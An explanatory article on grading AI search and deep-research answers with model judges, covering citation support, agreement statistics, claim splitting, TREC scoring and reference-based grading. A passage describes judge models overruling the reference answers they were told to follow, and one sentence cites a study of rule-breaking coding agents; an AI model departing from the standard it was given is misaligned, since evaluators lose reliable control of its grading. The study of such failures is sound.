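# Evaluating AI search answers with model judges: agreement with human raters and known failure modes

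## The parts of a search answer and the measures of agreement

An AI search engine retrieves web pages in response to a query and uses a language model to write a prose answer from them, with citations in the text. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its results page, work roughly like this, as do the answers from companies such as Perplexity. Deep-research tools do too, but they search for longer and return a report of many pages.

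Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers and researchers leave most of the grading of search answers to a second language model, the judge, which reads an answer and returns a verdict or a score. The judge can be wrong, and its scores are useful to the extent that they match what careful human raters would have decided about the same answers. Measuring that match is difficult because the result depends on which question the raters and the judge were answering and on how their agreement is calculated.

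### One answer taken apart

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) opens with a three-sentence answer to a question about the latest discoveries of the James Webb Space Telescope. The first sentence, which describes how the telescope is meant to look into the dusty clouds where stars and planets form, has no citation. The second credits the telescope with the first direct image of an exoplanet (a planet around another star) and a picture of the Pillars of Creation, a star-forming region, and cites a NASA page and a CNN page. The third, about plans to study the next object that arrives from interstellar space, cites another NASA page.

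A grader has a query, some pages, some sentences, and citations linking sentences to pages. The middle sentence makes two separate claims. A grader who works sentence by sentence must fail it if either claim is unsupported, while one who first splits it into claims can pass the supported one. Outsiders can see the pages the system cites, but usually not the others it read while writing.

A grader needs only the claim and the cited page to judge whether the page supports the claim. The first NASA page reports that astronomers confirmed an exoplanet with the telescope, which is not the same as photographing one, so Liu and colleagues mark it as no support. They give the CNN page partial support and the last citation full support.

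Judging whether a claim is true is a separate task that requires a reference answer or a grader who knows the subject. To judge whether an answer is complete, a grader needs a list of the facts it should contain, which researchers call nuggets. A grader can also compare two answers and pick the better one. This requires neither the source pages nor a list of nuggets, and it is easy to do on general impression.

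*UNH @ Rag4Reports* (Tran, McCarthy and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of judges built for a grading competition. The judges check three relations between a topic, a set of retrieved documents and a response: whether the response addresses the topic, whether the documents are relevant to the topic, and whether the response is faithful to the documents. If the documents are wrong, a response can do well on all three and still be wrong, because none of them tests whether the response is true.

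### Support and truth

The opening sentence about the telescope is true but unsupported, since it cites nothing. An answer that was supported but false spread on social media in May 2024, after people asked Google "How many rocks should I eat?" Google (2024) explained that a geological software company's website had republished satire on the subject, and that the AI Overview had faithfully linked to it. A grader who checks only support would have no reason to fail an answer that accurately summarizes satire.

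Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, later got the same effect on purpose. He published a page about an invented hot-dog-eating championship in South Dakota, with himself in first place, and a day later Google listed him first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists. The example comes from a New York Times report that the Miami Herald ran as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026). The report also describes an AI Overview claim that was false and unsupported by its cited source. Asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, the Overview stated that there was no record of his induction, but it linked to the organisation's list of inductees, which includes him.

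*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports how often AI search answers are correct but not fully supported by their sources. The AI start-up Oumi collected 1,609 AI Overviews on factual questions with known answers and had model judges grade them. About 9% got the answer wrong, 39% got it right with every claim supported, and 52% got it right but contained at least one claim that the cited sources did not support. A grader checking only correctness would have passed 91% of these answers, while one requiring support for every claim would have passed at most 48%. The gap would tend to be wider because correctness covered only the fact in the question while support covered everything in the answer, but this probably does not account for all of it.

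### The human audit of 2023

Liu and colleagues chose to measure support because it is difficult to decide what is true for all but the simplest claims, while a reader with a good citation can check the source and decide for themselves. In February and March 2023, they put 1,450 queries to four commercial engines (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat). The queries included old Google searches, essay questions from the All Souls College entrance exam, and questions collected from Reddit within five minutes of being posted.

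Thirty-four raters did the work. A rater first read the answer without its citations and scored its fluency and usefulness from 1 to 5. Then the rater struck out sentences that need no source, such as a question back to the user. The rule was strict, and "The sky is blue" still needed one. Finally the rater compared each remaining sentence with each page it cited, choosing full, partial or no support, and decided whether the pages taken together covered the whole sentence. Two scores come out of this:

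$$\text{citation recall} = \frac{\text{sentences that their citations fully support}}{\text{sentences that need a source}}$$

$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{T_{fs} + T_{ps}}{N}$$

$N$ is the number of citations in the answer, and $T_{fs}$ is the number that fully support their sentence. $T_{ps}$ is the number that support only part of their sentence, counted only when the cited pages together support the whole sentence and no single citation does. For example, if a sentence credits cycling with better heart health and lower cholesterol, and cites one page for each benefit, both citations count. By these rules the telescope answer scores one third on both measures. The CNN citation does not count, because none of the cited pages supports the claim about the exoplanet image.

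An engine needs high scores on both measures, because one that cited every web page after every sentence would have very high recall but very low precision.

| Engine | Citation recall | Citation precision | Usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| perplexity.ai | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.50 |

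On average across the four engines, citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences (citation recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. YouChat, which often cited nothing, lowered average recall considerably. The other three engines averaged 65% recall.

The last column is more worrying for anyone who wants to grade answers by reading them. The engine with the worst citations was rated most useful, and the engine with the most precise citations was rated least useful. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.96 between precision and usefulness, but that number can be reproduced from the table's four rows, so it deserves little confidence. Their explanation is still plausible. Bing Chat tended to copy or closely paraphrase its sources, so its citations were likely to support what it said, but its answers were poor when the sources didn't really address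 the question.

These figures are from early 2023, and the products have changed a great deal since. However, *DeepTRACE* (2025), an audit of AI search and deep-research tools, still found citation accuracy between 40% and 80%.

### Why judges took over

The 2023 audit was inexpensive for a research study. Raters took about four minutes per answer and earned $1.00 for each one with citations, so rating roughly 5,500 answers took about 365 hours and cost a few thousand dollars. The difficulty is repeating the work, because developers want a score after every change to the system and outside auditors are testing a system that keeps changing. Google switched AI Overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3 between Oumi's two rounds of testing, and according to the Miami Herald, the same query can produce a right answer and a wrong one seconds apart.

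Answers have also grown longer, and a deep-research report can contain hundreds of checkable statements. *DeepFact* (2026) describes single claims that took a person hours to settle because the evidence was scattered across technical papers. Suitable experts are also scarce. In the same pilot, specialists in one branch of language-model research were slower and less accurate on reports about a neighbouring branch. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), a study of citation mistakes in deep research, raters took about ten minutes per task at $35 an hour, or nearly $6 per task. For *DRBench Pro* (2026), a test of professional research tools, ten PhD-level raters covered 12 reports, while the model judge completed 2,304 evaluations for $629, or about 27 cents each.

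Audits moved gradually from human raters to model judges. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) sorts the earlier audits into fully manual ones and hybrids, in which people did part of the work and a model or a classifier did the rest. By 2026 the volume of claims had made human rating impractical. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) used a model judge to compare 98,020 claims from 7,491 AI Overviews with the pages they cited. At one minute per claim, a person would need more than 1,600 hours to check them all. The judge rated 89.0% of the claims as supported.

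Oumi's judge, evaluating the same product in the same few months, found support for only 67%. Part of the difference surely comes from the queries, since Xu and colleagues used trending searches and Oumi used hard trivia. The judges also checked claims against different texts. Xu and colleagues supplied the full text of the cited pages, excluding social media, while Oumi supplied only the fragments that the links pointed to. A claim whose evidence sits two paragraphs below the fragment would therefore count as supported in the first study but not in the second. Neither study shows how much of the 22-point gap comes from the queries and how much from these different standards of support.

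### Counting agreement

Suppose a person and a judge label the same 100 claims, and the person's labels count as correct (the gold labels).

| | Judge: supported | Judge: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human: supported** | 87 | 3 | 90 |
| **Human: unsupported** | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| **Total** | 95 | 5 | 100 |

Percent agreement is the share of claims with matching labels:

$$p_o = \frac{87 + 2}{100} = 0.89$$

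That agreement rate is less impressive than it sounds, because a judge that marked every claim as supported without reading it would match the person on 90 claims out of 100, more than the real judge did.

Cohen's kappa is the usual remedy. It subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each kept to their own proportions of labels but handed them out at random. The person passes 90% of claims and the judge 95%, so chance alone would have them both passing a claim 85.5% of the time and both failing it 0.5% of the time:

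$$p_e = 0.90 \times 0.95 + 0.10 \times 0.05 = 0.86$$

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.89 - 0.86}{1 - 0.86} \approx 0.21$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and exactly 0 for a judge that approves everything. Under Landis and Koch's commonly used labels, a kappa from 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", which seems generous here. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), which compares automatic classifiers of model reasoning, shows that percent agreement and kappa can move in opposite directions on real data. Two classifiers agreed on 82.3% of one batch and 80.8% of another, but kappa was 0.35 for the first and 0.42 for the second.

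The same caution applies to human raters. Pairs of raters in the 2023 audit agreed 82.2% of the time on whether a sentence had full support, and 94.6% of the time on whether it needed a source. Since about half the sentences had full support, the 82.2% corresponds to a kappa of very roughly 0.64. Nearly every sentence needed a source, so raters would often agree on that question by chance, and the 94.6% may well represent less agreement beyond chance than the 82.2%.

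A wide gap between percent agreement and kappa can have causes other than the correction for chance. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a collection of paired chatbot answers with human preferences, and found that 85% agreement corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48. The paper attributes the gap to the correction for chance, but that could explain all of it only if chance agreement were about 71%. If the human labels are split evenly between "A", "B" and "tie", as the paper says, chance agreement is about 33%. Ties are a more likely cause, because the percent agreement leaves out pairs that people called a tie, while the kappa appears to include them.

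Kappa can be misleading when one label is rare, because it can be low even for a judge that is usually right. Feinstein and Cicchetti described this problem in 1990. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of rule-breaking by coding agents, reports a judge with a kappa of 0.85 on one kind of violation and −0.01 on another, and attributes most of the subzero scores to how rare those violations were. If a judge checks 1,000 claims, of which 20 are unsupported, and gets one in ten of each kind wrong, it rejects 98 supported claims and accepts 2 unsupported ones. Its kappa is 0.24, hardly better than that of the judge in the table, though it catches 18 of 20 unsupported claims and the judge in the table catches 2 of 10.

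*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues on these grounds that agreement statistics answer the wrong question once gold labels exist, and that one should look at how the judge does on each class separately. For search answers this means two error rates:

$$\text{false pass rate} = \frac{\text{unsupported claims the judge accepts}}{\text{all unsupported claims}} = \frac{8}{10} = 80\%$$

$$\text{false fail rate} = \frac{\text{supported claims the judge rejects}}{\text{all supported claims}} = \frac{3}{90} \approx 3.3\%$$

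Papers usually call these the false positive rate and the false negative rate. The false pass rate shows the problem with the judge in the table, which passes 8 of the 10 unsupported claims. It is also the least certain of these measures because it is based on only ten claims, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 49% to 94%. Mistakes in the gold labels also affect it. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), a comparison of human and model judges in a US evaluation campaign for search systems, found that people mislabelled sentences because they had not read the passage carefully.

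All of this concerns agreement on single claims, or item-level agreement. Often the person running the test only wants to know which system is best. For that there is Kendall's tau, which takes every pair of systems and asks whether two rankings put them in the same order. With $n$ systems, no ties, $C$ pairs in the same order and $D$ pairs in opposite orders:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

The four engines of 2023 make six pairs. Citation recall and citation precision order four of those pairs the same way and two differently, so tau is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. Precision and usefulness order only one pair the same way, so tau is (1 − 5)/6, or −0.67. A judge that ranked the engines by how useful their answers looked would therefore have nearly reversed the precision ranking. A tau of 0.22 can be considered low, because Tran and colleagues reached that level of agreement with the human ranking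 by ordering systems only by the length of their reports.

A judge can have high system-level agreement and still judge single claims very poorly. If the judge from the table, with the same two error rates, grades a second system that has support for only half its claims, it will report 88% support for that system and 95% for the first. The ranking is correct, so tau is a perfect 1, but the judge reports a gap of about 7 points when the real gap is 40.

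## Grading whether a cited page supports a claim

Producing a support score takes six steps. Software splits the answer into claims, pairs each claim with its citations, checks that the links open and fetches the pages. The judge then labels each claim, and a formula turns the labels into a percentage. A mistake at any step affects that percentage, so a reader who sees a citation accuracy of 70% can't tell how much of the other 30% is due to bad citations and how much is due to paywalls, badly split claims or pages the judge saw only in part.

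### Splitting the answer into claims

The simplest unit to grade is the sentence. *DeepTRACE* gives the whole answer to a language model, which copies out every sentence unchanged and marks it as either part of the answer or filler (such as "That's a great question!"). *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of answers to clinical questions, uses ordinary software to split each answer into sentences and a language model only to discard sentences that make no checkable claim. It has to remove its citation markers first, because they contain quotes and the software would treat full stops inside them as the ends of sentences.

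Other pipelines split sentences into smaller pieces. The splitting instructions in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) require each piece to state a single fact and make sense on its own. The splitter may separate two parallel facts joined by "and", but it must not cut a clause off from its subject.

If a splitter leaves a compound claim whole, the judge may pass it when the evidence supports only one half. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found this repeatedly among its misclassified claims. Splitting too finely can instead cause the judge to reject supported claims. Suppose a claim passes only when all its pieces pass, and the judge wrongly rejects one supported piece in ten. If its errors are independent, it will reject 19% of supported claims split in two and 27% of those split in three. *AtomCite* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes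 a system that checks citations to pages of scanned documents and judges each claim whole against the cited page.

Splitters also sometimes add claims that the answer doesn't contain. *MedRAGChecker* (2026), which presents a checker for biomedical answers, includes a manual inspection of 50 sets of extracted claims. Twelve sets contained facts split into redundant pieces, eight contained facts wrongly merged, and three contained a claim that was not in the answer. One answer only mentioned ACE inhibitors, a type of blood-pressure drug, and the splitter added that doctors prefer them to another type for diabetic patients. The paper describes it as reassuring that its checker then marked such claims as unsupported. But if the aim is to score the answer, this makes the problem worse, because the answer loses credit for something it never claimed.

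### Pairing claims with citations

A citation marker in running text doesn't show how many of the preceding sentences it is meant to cover, so the pipeline needs a rule. Zhang and colleagues normally credit a marker only to the nearest claim before it. Under that rule, 50% of the claims by GPT-4.1 mini, an older and smaller model, had a citation. The figure was 84% when a marker could cover the three claims before it, because this model tends to group its citations at the end. For GPT-5 mini, the figure was 100% under both rules.

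*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. This matches how many people write, and it leaves fewer claims without a source. It can also make an accurate citation look inaccurate, because a page cited only for the last sentence must also support the earlier ones.

*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for deep-research reports, matches uncited claims to sources by meaning instead of position. In its example, a report cites a source for the efficiency of a new kind of solar cell, and the next sentence attributes the improvement to the layering of materials without citing anything. A language model identifies that the second sentence depends on the first, and the judge checks it against the first sentence's source. A later claim that the panels can survive a Category 4 hurricane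 depends on nothing earlier, so it has no source. If the model links the wrong sentences, the damage should be limited, because the judge still has to find support for the claim on the page.

### Opening and reading the page

Checking whether a link works doesn't require a language model. Onweller and colleagues score a link 1 if the page returns readable content, and 0 if it is missing, blocks the request or takes too long. How an evaluation then treats unreadable pages matters more. The tool used to retrieve pages for *DeepTRACE* failed on roughly 15% of addresses, mostly because of paywalls and missing pages. The audit excluded those sources from any calculation that needed the page's text, on the grounds that users probably couldn't read them either.

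Suppose an answer set has 100 citations, of which 15 lead to unreadable pages and 60 others support their claims. Precision is 60/85, or 71%, if the unreadable pages are excluded, and 60% if they count as failures. Neither treatment is clearly right, because excluding unreadable pages leaves dead links unpenalized, while counting them as failures penalizes an answer for citing a journal article that any subscriber could check.

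Pages that do open may be too long to show the judge in full. Onweller and colleagues cut the page at 5,000 characters, perhaps 800 words, before asking whether it is on the same topic as the claim. Other pipelines split a long source into chunks and show the judge only those that a search tool ranks highest. *Peerify* (2026), a test of claim checkers on research manuscripts, includes a set of claims taken from the manuscripts themselves, so every claim has support. Yet for every search tool tested, the share of supporting passages among the ten highest-ranked chunks stayed below 55%. A judge shown only chunks without support would be correct to answer "not determined" for that text, even though the full source supports the claim.

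Extracting the text can also lose the evidence, for example when it sits in a table, a stamp or a signature. Qian and colleagues ran the same checking system on scanned documents with and without the page images. A Gemini model recognised 60% of the supported claims from the plain extracted text and 90% when it also had the images.

### Asking the judge for a label

An early framework, AIS (Attributable to Identified Sources), set out how human raters should decide whether a source supports a statement, and AutoAIS later automated that decision. The 2023 benchmark ALCE scored citations with an entailment model, a comparatively small model trained to detect whether one text follows from another. Most of the current systems described here prompt a general-purpose language model instead.

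A well-documented prompt of this kind comes from the 2024 RAG Track of TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, which the US standards agency NIST organises. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, meaning that a model writes its answer from retrieved documents. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* reproduces the prompt in full. The judge, GPT-4o, received one sentence and one cited passage, typically of 500 to 1,000 characters. The prompt warns that a fluent answer may contain slight inaccuracies, and suggests a test: would it be accurate to write "according to the citation" and then the statement? The judge then picks one of three labels:

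- **Full support:** the passage supports all the information in the statement.
- **Partial support:** the passage supports some parts, but others are missing from it.
- **No support:** the passage does not support any part of the statement.

GPT-4o was instructed to return only the label and to use its best judgment when unsure. Other prompts settle doubtful cases differently. Onweller and colleagues use only two outcomes, and a claim fails if the page contradicts it, doesn't mention it or leaves the matter uncertain. The *DeepTRACE* prompt offers "full", "partial" and "none", but the audit then records only a yes or no for each claim, and the paper doesn't explain whether "partial" counts as yes or no. That choice could change the results considerably.

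Sentences with several citations are awkward for all these designs. TREC allowed up to 20 per sentence in 2024, but the organisers lacked the resources to have people read them all, so they judged only the first. They also tried showing GPT-4o several passages at once, but thought it did better with one. When passages are judged separately, two pages that each support half of a sentence both get "partial support", and the labels don't show that together they support all of it. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) reports that the 2025 round still graded each sentence with the same three labels, and used the model GPT-OSS 120B as its automatic judge. *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (2026), a participant's paper, reports that by 2026 the rules allowed at most three citations, strongest first.

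### Adding up the labels

TREC gives full support a weight of 1, partial support 0.5 and no support 0. Its organisers illustrate the scoring with an answer of three sentences:

| Sentence | Citation | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Passage A | Partial support | 0.5 |
| 2 | Passage B | Full support | 1 |
| 3 | None | No support | 0 |

Weighted precision divides the total weight by the number of judged citations, and weighted recall divides it by the number of sentences:

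$$\text{weighted precision} = \frac{0.5 + 1}{2} = 0.75 \qquad \text{weighted recall} = \frac{0.5 + 1}{3} = 0.5$$

The 2023 audit by Liu, Zhang and Liang gave no half marks, and under its rules the same answer would score 0.5 and 0.33. Scores from the two schemes are therefore not comparable, even though both sets are called precision and recall.

Half marks also hide differences that most readers would want to know about. An answer scores 0.5 if every sentence is partly supported, but it also scores 0.5 if half the sentences are fully supported and the other half have citations that don't support them at all.

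TREC judged only one citation per sentence in 2024, so its precision and recall scores differ only when some sentences cite nothing. One entry scored 0.698 for precision and 0.445 for recall, so it gave citations for a bit under two thirds of its sentences. The entry with the highest precision averaged fewer than five sentences per answer.

A participant can also raise precision by deleting citations. In the example above, removing the citation from the first sentence raises precision from 0.75 to 1 but lowers recall from 0.5 to 0.33. If a sentence has a good citation and a bad one, and the judge reads both, deleting the bad one may not lower recall. *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* examines this trade-off.

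### A parser for deep-research reports

Onweller and colleagues at PricewaterhouseCoopers extract citations with a parser so that the step gives the same result every time. The models they tested write reports in Markdown, a simple formatting language, so the parser can find every citation from the formatting alone. It recognises numbered references, footnotes and links, expands ranges such as "1–3", and ignores anything inside blocks of code. The method then checks whether each link works, whether the page is on the same topic as the claim, and whether it supports the claim's facts, numbers and dates. The paper calls the last check factual accuracy, but the check compares the claim only with the cited page, so it doesn't establish whether the claim is true.

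The study covers 14 models and 130 research queries. For the 11 leading commercial models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were relevant, but only 39% to 77% of claims passed the last check, for whether the page supports the claim. The three open-weight models did worse, and produced a cited report in only 17% to 40% of attempts. A working link to a relevant page is therefore weak evidence that the page supports the claim.

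The group also varied how many tool calls (searches and page visits) two of the models could make:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: claims supported | Claude Opus 4.6: claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The average fall is 42 percentage points, while the shares of working links and relevant pages stayed above 92%. Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload, in which a model given more pages mixes up which page said what. That is plausible, but the pairing rule may also contribute. If more searching leads to longer passages with a single citation at the end, the parser will assign more sentences to each page. The starting figures are also uncertain, since a report based on two tool calls can't have many sources. The group tested the judge only lightly,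 reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand, and doesn't report how often the reviewers agreed with it.

### Every claim against every source

A judge that looks only at the cited page can't distinguish a claim with no support anywhere from a claim with the wrong page attached. *DeepTRACE* separates them by checking every statement against every source the answer lists. It builds two grids with a row for each statement and a column for each source. In the citation grid, $C$, a cell is 1 if the statement cites the source. In the support grid, $S$, a cell is 1 if the judge finds that the source supports the statement. Multiplying the grids cell by cell leaves a 1 wherever a citation is accurate:

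$$\text{citation accuracy} = \frac{\sum C \odot S}{\sum C} \qquad \text{citation thoroughness} = \frac{\sum C \odot S}{\sum S}$$

The paper's example answer has seven statements, five sources and seven citations. The judge finds ten cases where a source supports a statement, and the answer cites four of them. Accuracy, the share of citations that are supported, is 4/7. Thoroughness, the share of support cases that are cited, is 4/10. One of the six relevant statements has an empty row in the support grid, so no listed source supports it.

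Perplexity's ordinary search answers show why the second grid is useful. Only 49% of their citations were accurate, but only 32% of the relevant statements had no support in the listed sources. Many of the inaccurate citations therefore pointed to the wrong page when another listed page supported the statement. Thoroughness is less informative because it lowers an answer's score for not citing every page that makes the same point, when a reader needs only one.

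The method checks every statement against every source, so the number of checks grows quickly. An answer with 12 statements and four sources needs 48 checks, but You.com's deep-research reports averaged about 53 statements and 57 sources, or about 3,000 checks per report. The judge's verdicts correlated moderately with human labels (0.62 on 100 test cases).

The results for deep-research tools also need some caution. For three of the seven configurations, the percentages of relevant and unsupported statements add up to exactly 100. The definitions don't require this, which suggests a mistake in the table or the calculation.

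### Judging the quote alone

Zhang and colleagues told 14 models to answer 222 clinical questions from published guidelines and to attach a short verbatim quote to every claim. Ordinary software checks that each quote appears in the cited section, allowing for formatting differences and an ellipsis in the middle. The judge then sees only the question, the claim and its quotes, rather than the whole page. This avoids the problem of long pages and puts the judge in a position much like that of a busy doctor who reads the quote without opening the guideline.

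The judge chooses between full support, partial support, no support and contradiction, and must choose contradiction if a quote contradicts any part of the claim. It may use the question to work out which patient the claim is about, but not as evidence. If the choice between two verdicts is, in the prompt's words, a "true toss-up", it must pick the one that gives less credit. The final verdict is the majority of three runs.

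In one claim, Claude Opus 5 recommended counselling a patient about taking low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy to lower her risk of preeclampsia. The attached quote gave the dose and the purpose but not when to start, so it only partly supported the claim. Such gaps were typical for Claude Opus 5. It attached a genuine quote to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1% of them. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 98.3% and 75.6%.

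Most of the missing evidence was elsewhere in the guideline sections that Claude Opus 5 had read. When a separate call to DeepSeek V4 Flash searched those sections for text to complete the partly supported claims, the supported share rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. The higher figure may be too high, because the same model also decided whether the text it found was sufficient. Still, the 48-point gap between judging the quote and judging the section makes it more plausible that Oumi's lower score for AI Overviews came partly from showing its judge only fragments of pages.

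The results also depended on which model was the judge. DeepSeek V4 Flash rated 73.5% of the quoted claims by Gemini 3.8 Flash as fully supported. GPT-5 mini gave that rating to 67.6% of the same claims, and Grok 4.3 to only 53.6%. DeepSeek V4 Flash agreed well with two human raters on 70 cases (kappa of 0.86 and 0.81), although both raters were authors of the study.

### Claims that the splitter lost

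Tests like this one start from a list of claims that the pipeline has already extracted. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) are unusually open about what that leaves out in their paper on *GANDR*, a system that drafts legal answers and labels each claim as supported, partly supported, unsupported or miscited. Two law-trained annotators labelled 148 of these claims without seeing the system's verdicts, and the labels they agreed on, for 131 claims, became the gold labels. If every verdict except "supported" counts as a warning, 80% of the system's warnings were justified, and it warned about 88% of the claims that the annotators faulted.

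The 88% overstates how many faulty claims the system would catch in ordinary use, partly because of how the claims were sampled. The sample contained 37 claims from each of the four verdicts, so three quarters of it carried a warning. Only one set of counts fits the published rates. The system caught 77 of the 88 faulty claims, and the other 11 were among the 35 claims it passed, so nearly a third of the claims it passed were faulty. If it passed three out of four claims in ordinary use, and the same shares of passed and flagged claims were faulty, it would catch fewer than half of the faulty ones.

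The other reason is that the annotators judged only the claims that GANDR's splitter had listed and did not look for claims in the answers themselves. If the splitter had dropped an invented precedent, nobody would have counted it as a miss. Qian and colleagues therefore describe their figure as an upper bound. If the splitter loses one faulty claim in ten, a judge that catches 88% of the rest catches only 79% of the total, but the measured rate would still be 88%. *MedRAGChecker* sorts the errors found in its inspection into claims split too finely, claims wrongly merged and claims invented, with no category for claims left out. To find omitted claims, annotators would have to read the whole answer and write down its claims before seeing the software's list.

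## Grading correctness and completeness

Evaluators usually tell a judge what a good answer contains by giving it a reference answer, a list of nuggets or a rubric, or they let the judge search the web.

A small study of a university chatbot suggests that an answer's correctness can be harder to grade than its support in source documents. In *Unjamming Deferrals*, Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026) put 43 questions to JAMN Bot, which helps students who want to postpone an exam. Three people and a GPT-5.4 judge scored each reply from 0 to 2 for groundedness (whether the university's policy documents support it) and for correctness. The judge's kappa with the human consensus was 0.400 for groundedness but only 0.144 for correctness. The judge also gave higher correctness scores, averaging 1.44 against the raters' 1.24. The raters agreed less with each other about correctness (average kappa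 0.60, against 0.87 for groundedness), so the judge's errors don't fully explain its lower kappa on correctness.

The pattern reversed when the group tested a full-precision version of the same small model, which gave better answers. Kappa was 0.463 for correctness and 0.389 for groundedness. Farinas and colleagues conclude that judges and people agree more about correctness when the answers are good. That is plausible, but all four kappas are imprecise because each test had only about 40 answers, and the two versions also ran on different software. The raters' average correctness score was 0.19 higher for the full-precision version, but the judge's was only about 0.04 higher, so a university that relied on the judge would have missed most of the improvement.

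### Matching a reference answer

In reference grading, the judge receives a question, a reference answer already established as correct, and the answer to be graded. It checks whether the two answers agree, which requires no knowledge of the subject. If the question asks for the world's tallest building and the reference is "Burj Khalifa", the judge should pass a paragraph that names the Burj Khalifa and adds that it is in Dubai.

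Model judges grade correctness fairly well when they have a reference answer. In *SAGE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2025) had GPT-4 grade answers to trivia questions from AmbigQA, which has many ambiguous questions, and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one page. GPT-4's kappa with the majority vote of three graduate researchers ranged from 0.70 to 0.90, compared with 0.48 to 0.60 for software that looked for an exact match. Both GPT-4 and the researchers had the reference answers, so these figures show that GPT-4 compares two answers much as people do. If a reference were wrong, GPT-4 and the researchers could agree on the wrong grade.

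Reference answers also go out of date. Badshah and colleagues discuss the question "Where is EMNLP this year?", which refers to a conference on language processing. The correct answer was Suzhou in 2025 and is Hungary in 2026, so a judge using last year's reference would now mark correct answers wrong.

### When the judge overrules the reference

A judge may also use knowledge from its training, even when told to follow the reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Against the Reference* by replacing correct references with wrong ones. For a question about goalkeepers whose answer was Gianluigi Buffon, a "plausible" swap changed the reference to Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper, and a "random" swap changed it to Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer. The judge then graded one answer that named Buffon and one that named the replacement, and it was supposed to accept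 whichever matched the reference.

The effect was largest for random swaps on SciQ, a set of science questions:

| Judge | Accuracy with the original reference | Accuracy with a random swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

Half the answers in each test matched the reference, so a judge that rejected every answer would score 50%. GPT-4o scored no higher. The typical mistake was to reject an answer that exactly matched the swapped reference.

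Lee and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of model judges, but their results suggest it is mostly a problem with older models and models that don't reason before answering. GPT-5 lost less than 3 points on every set of questions. Changing the prompt only partly helped GPT-4o. A more direct instruction reduced its loss from 37 points to 23 on a set of ordinary search questions, but asking it to reason step by step increased its loss on SciQ from 49 points to 66, apparently because it used the reasoning to argue for its own answer.

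The judges overruled the reference most often where high confidence was warranted, such as on famous people and facts that never change. They did so much less often on facts that change quickly, which helps when grading search answers about recent events. Overruling a reference can be useful when the reference is wrong, but the evaluator will then be reporting agreement with the references even though the judge graded partly by another standard.

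### Counting nuggets

A single reference answer is little use for a question such as "How did African rulers contribute to the triangle trade?" A good reply needs several facts, and different replies can arrange them in very different ways. TREC has graded answers to such questions by counting nuggets since 2003. At first people wrote the nuggets and looked for them in each answer. For the 2024 RAG Track, Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, automated both jobs with a system called AutoNuggetizer, which works as follows:

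1. Another model, or a person, selects passages that are at least related to the question.
2. GPT-4o goes through the passages and keeps updating a list of up to 30 nuggets of at most 12 words each, with the most important first.
3. GPT-4o labels each nugget "vital" if a good answer must contain it and "okay" if it is merely worth having. The system keeps the top 20.
4. GPT-4o reads each answer and marks every nugget as fully present, partly present or absent. TREC's own labels use the word "support" here, although this step doesn't involve any source.

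The main score counts only vital nuggets and gives no credit for partial matches:

$$\text{strict vital recall} = \frac{\text{vital nuggets fully present in the answer}}{\text{all vital nuggets}}$$

Pradeep and colleagues show five of the nuggets for the question about African rulers, with GPT-4o's verdicts on one answer:

| Nugget | Importance | In the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers captured people and sold them to Europeans | Vital | Fully |
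| Rulers waged wars to capture more slaves | Vital | No |
| Rulers exchanged slaves for firearms | Vital | Partly |
| Rulers' involvement was crucial to the scale of the trade | Vital | Fully |
| The trade increased slavery within Africa | Okay | Partly |

On these five nuggets alone, the answer would score 2/4, or 0.5.

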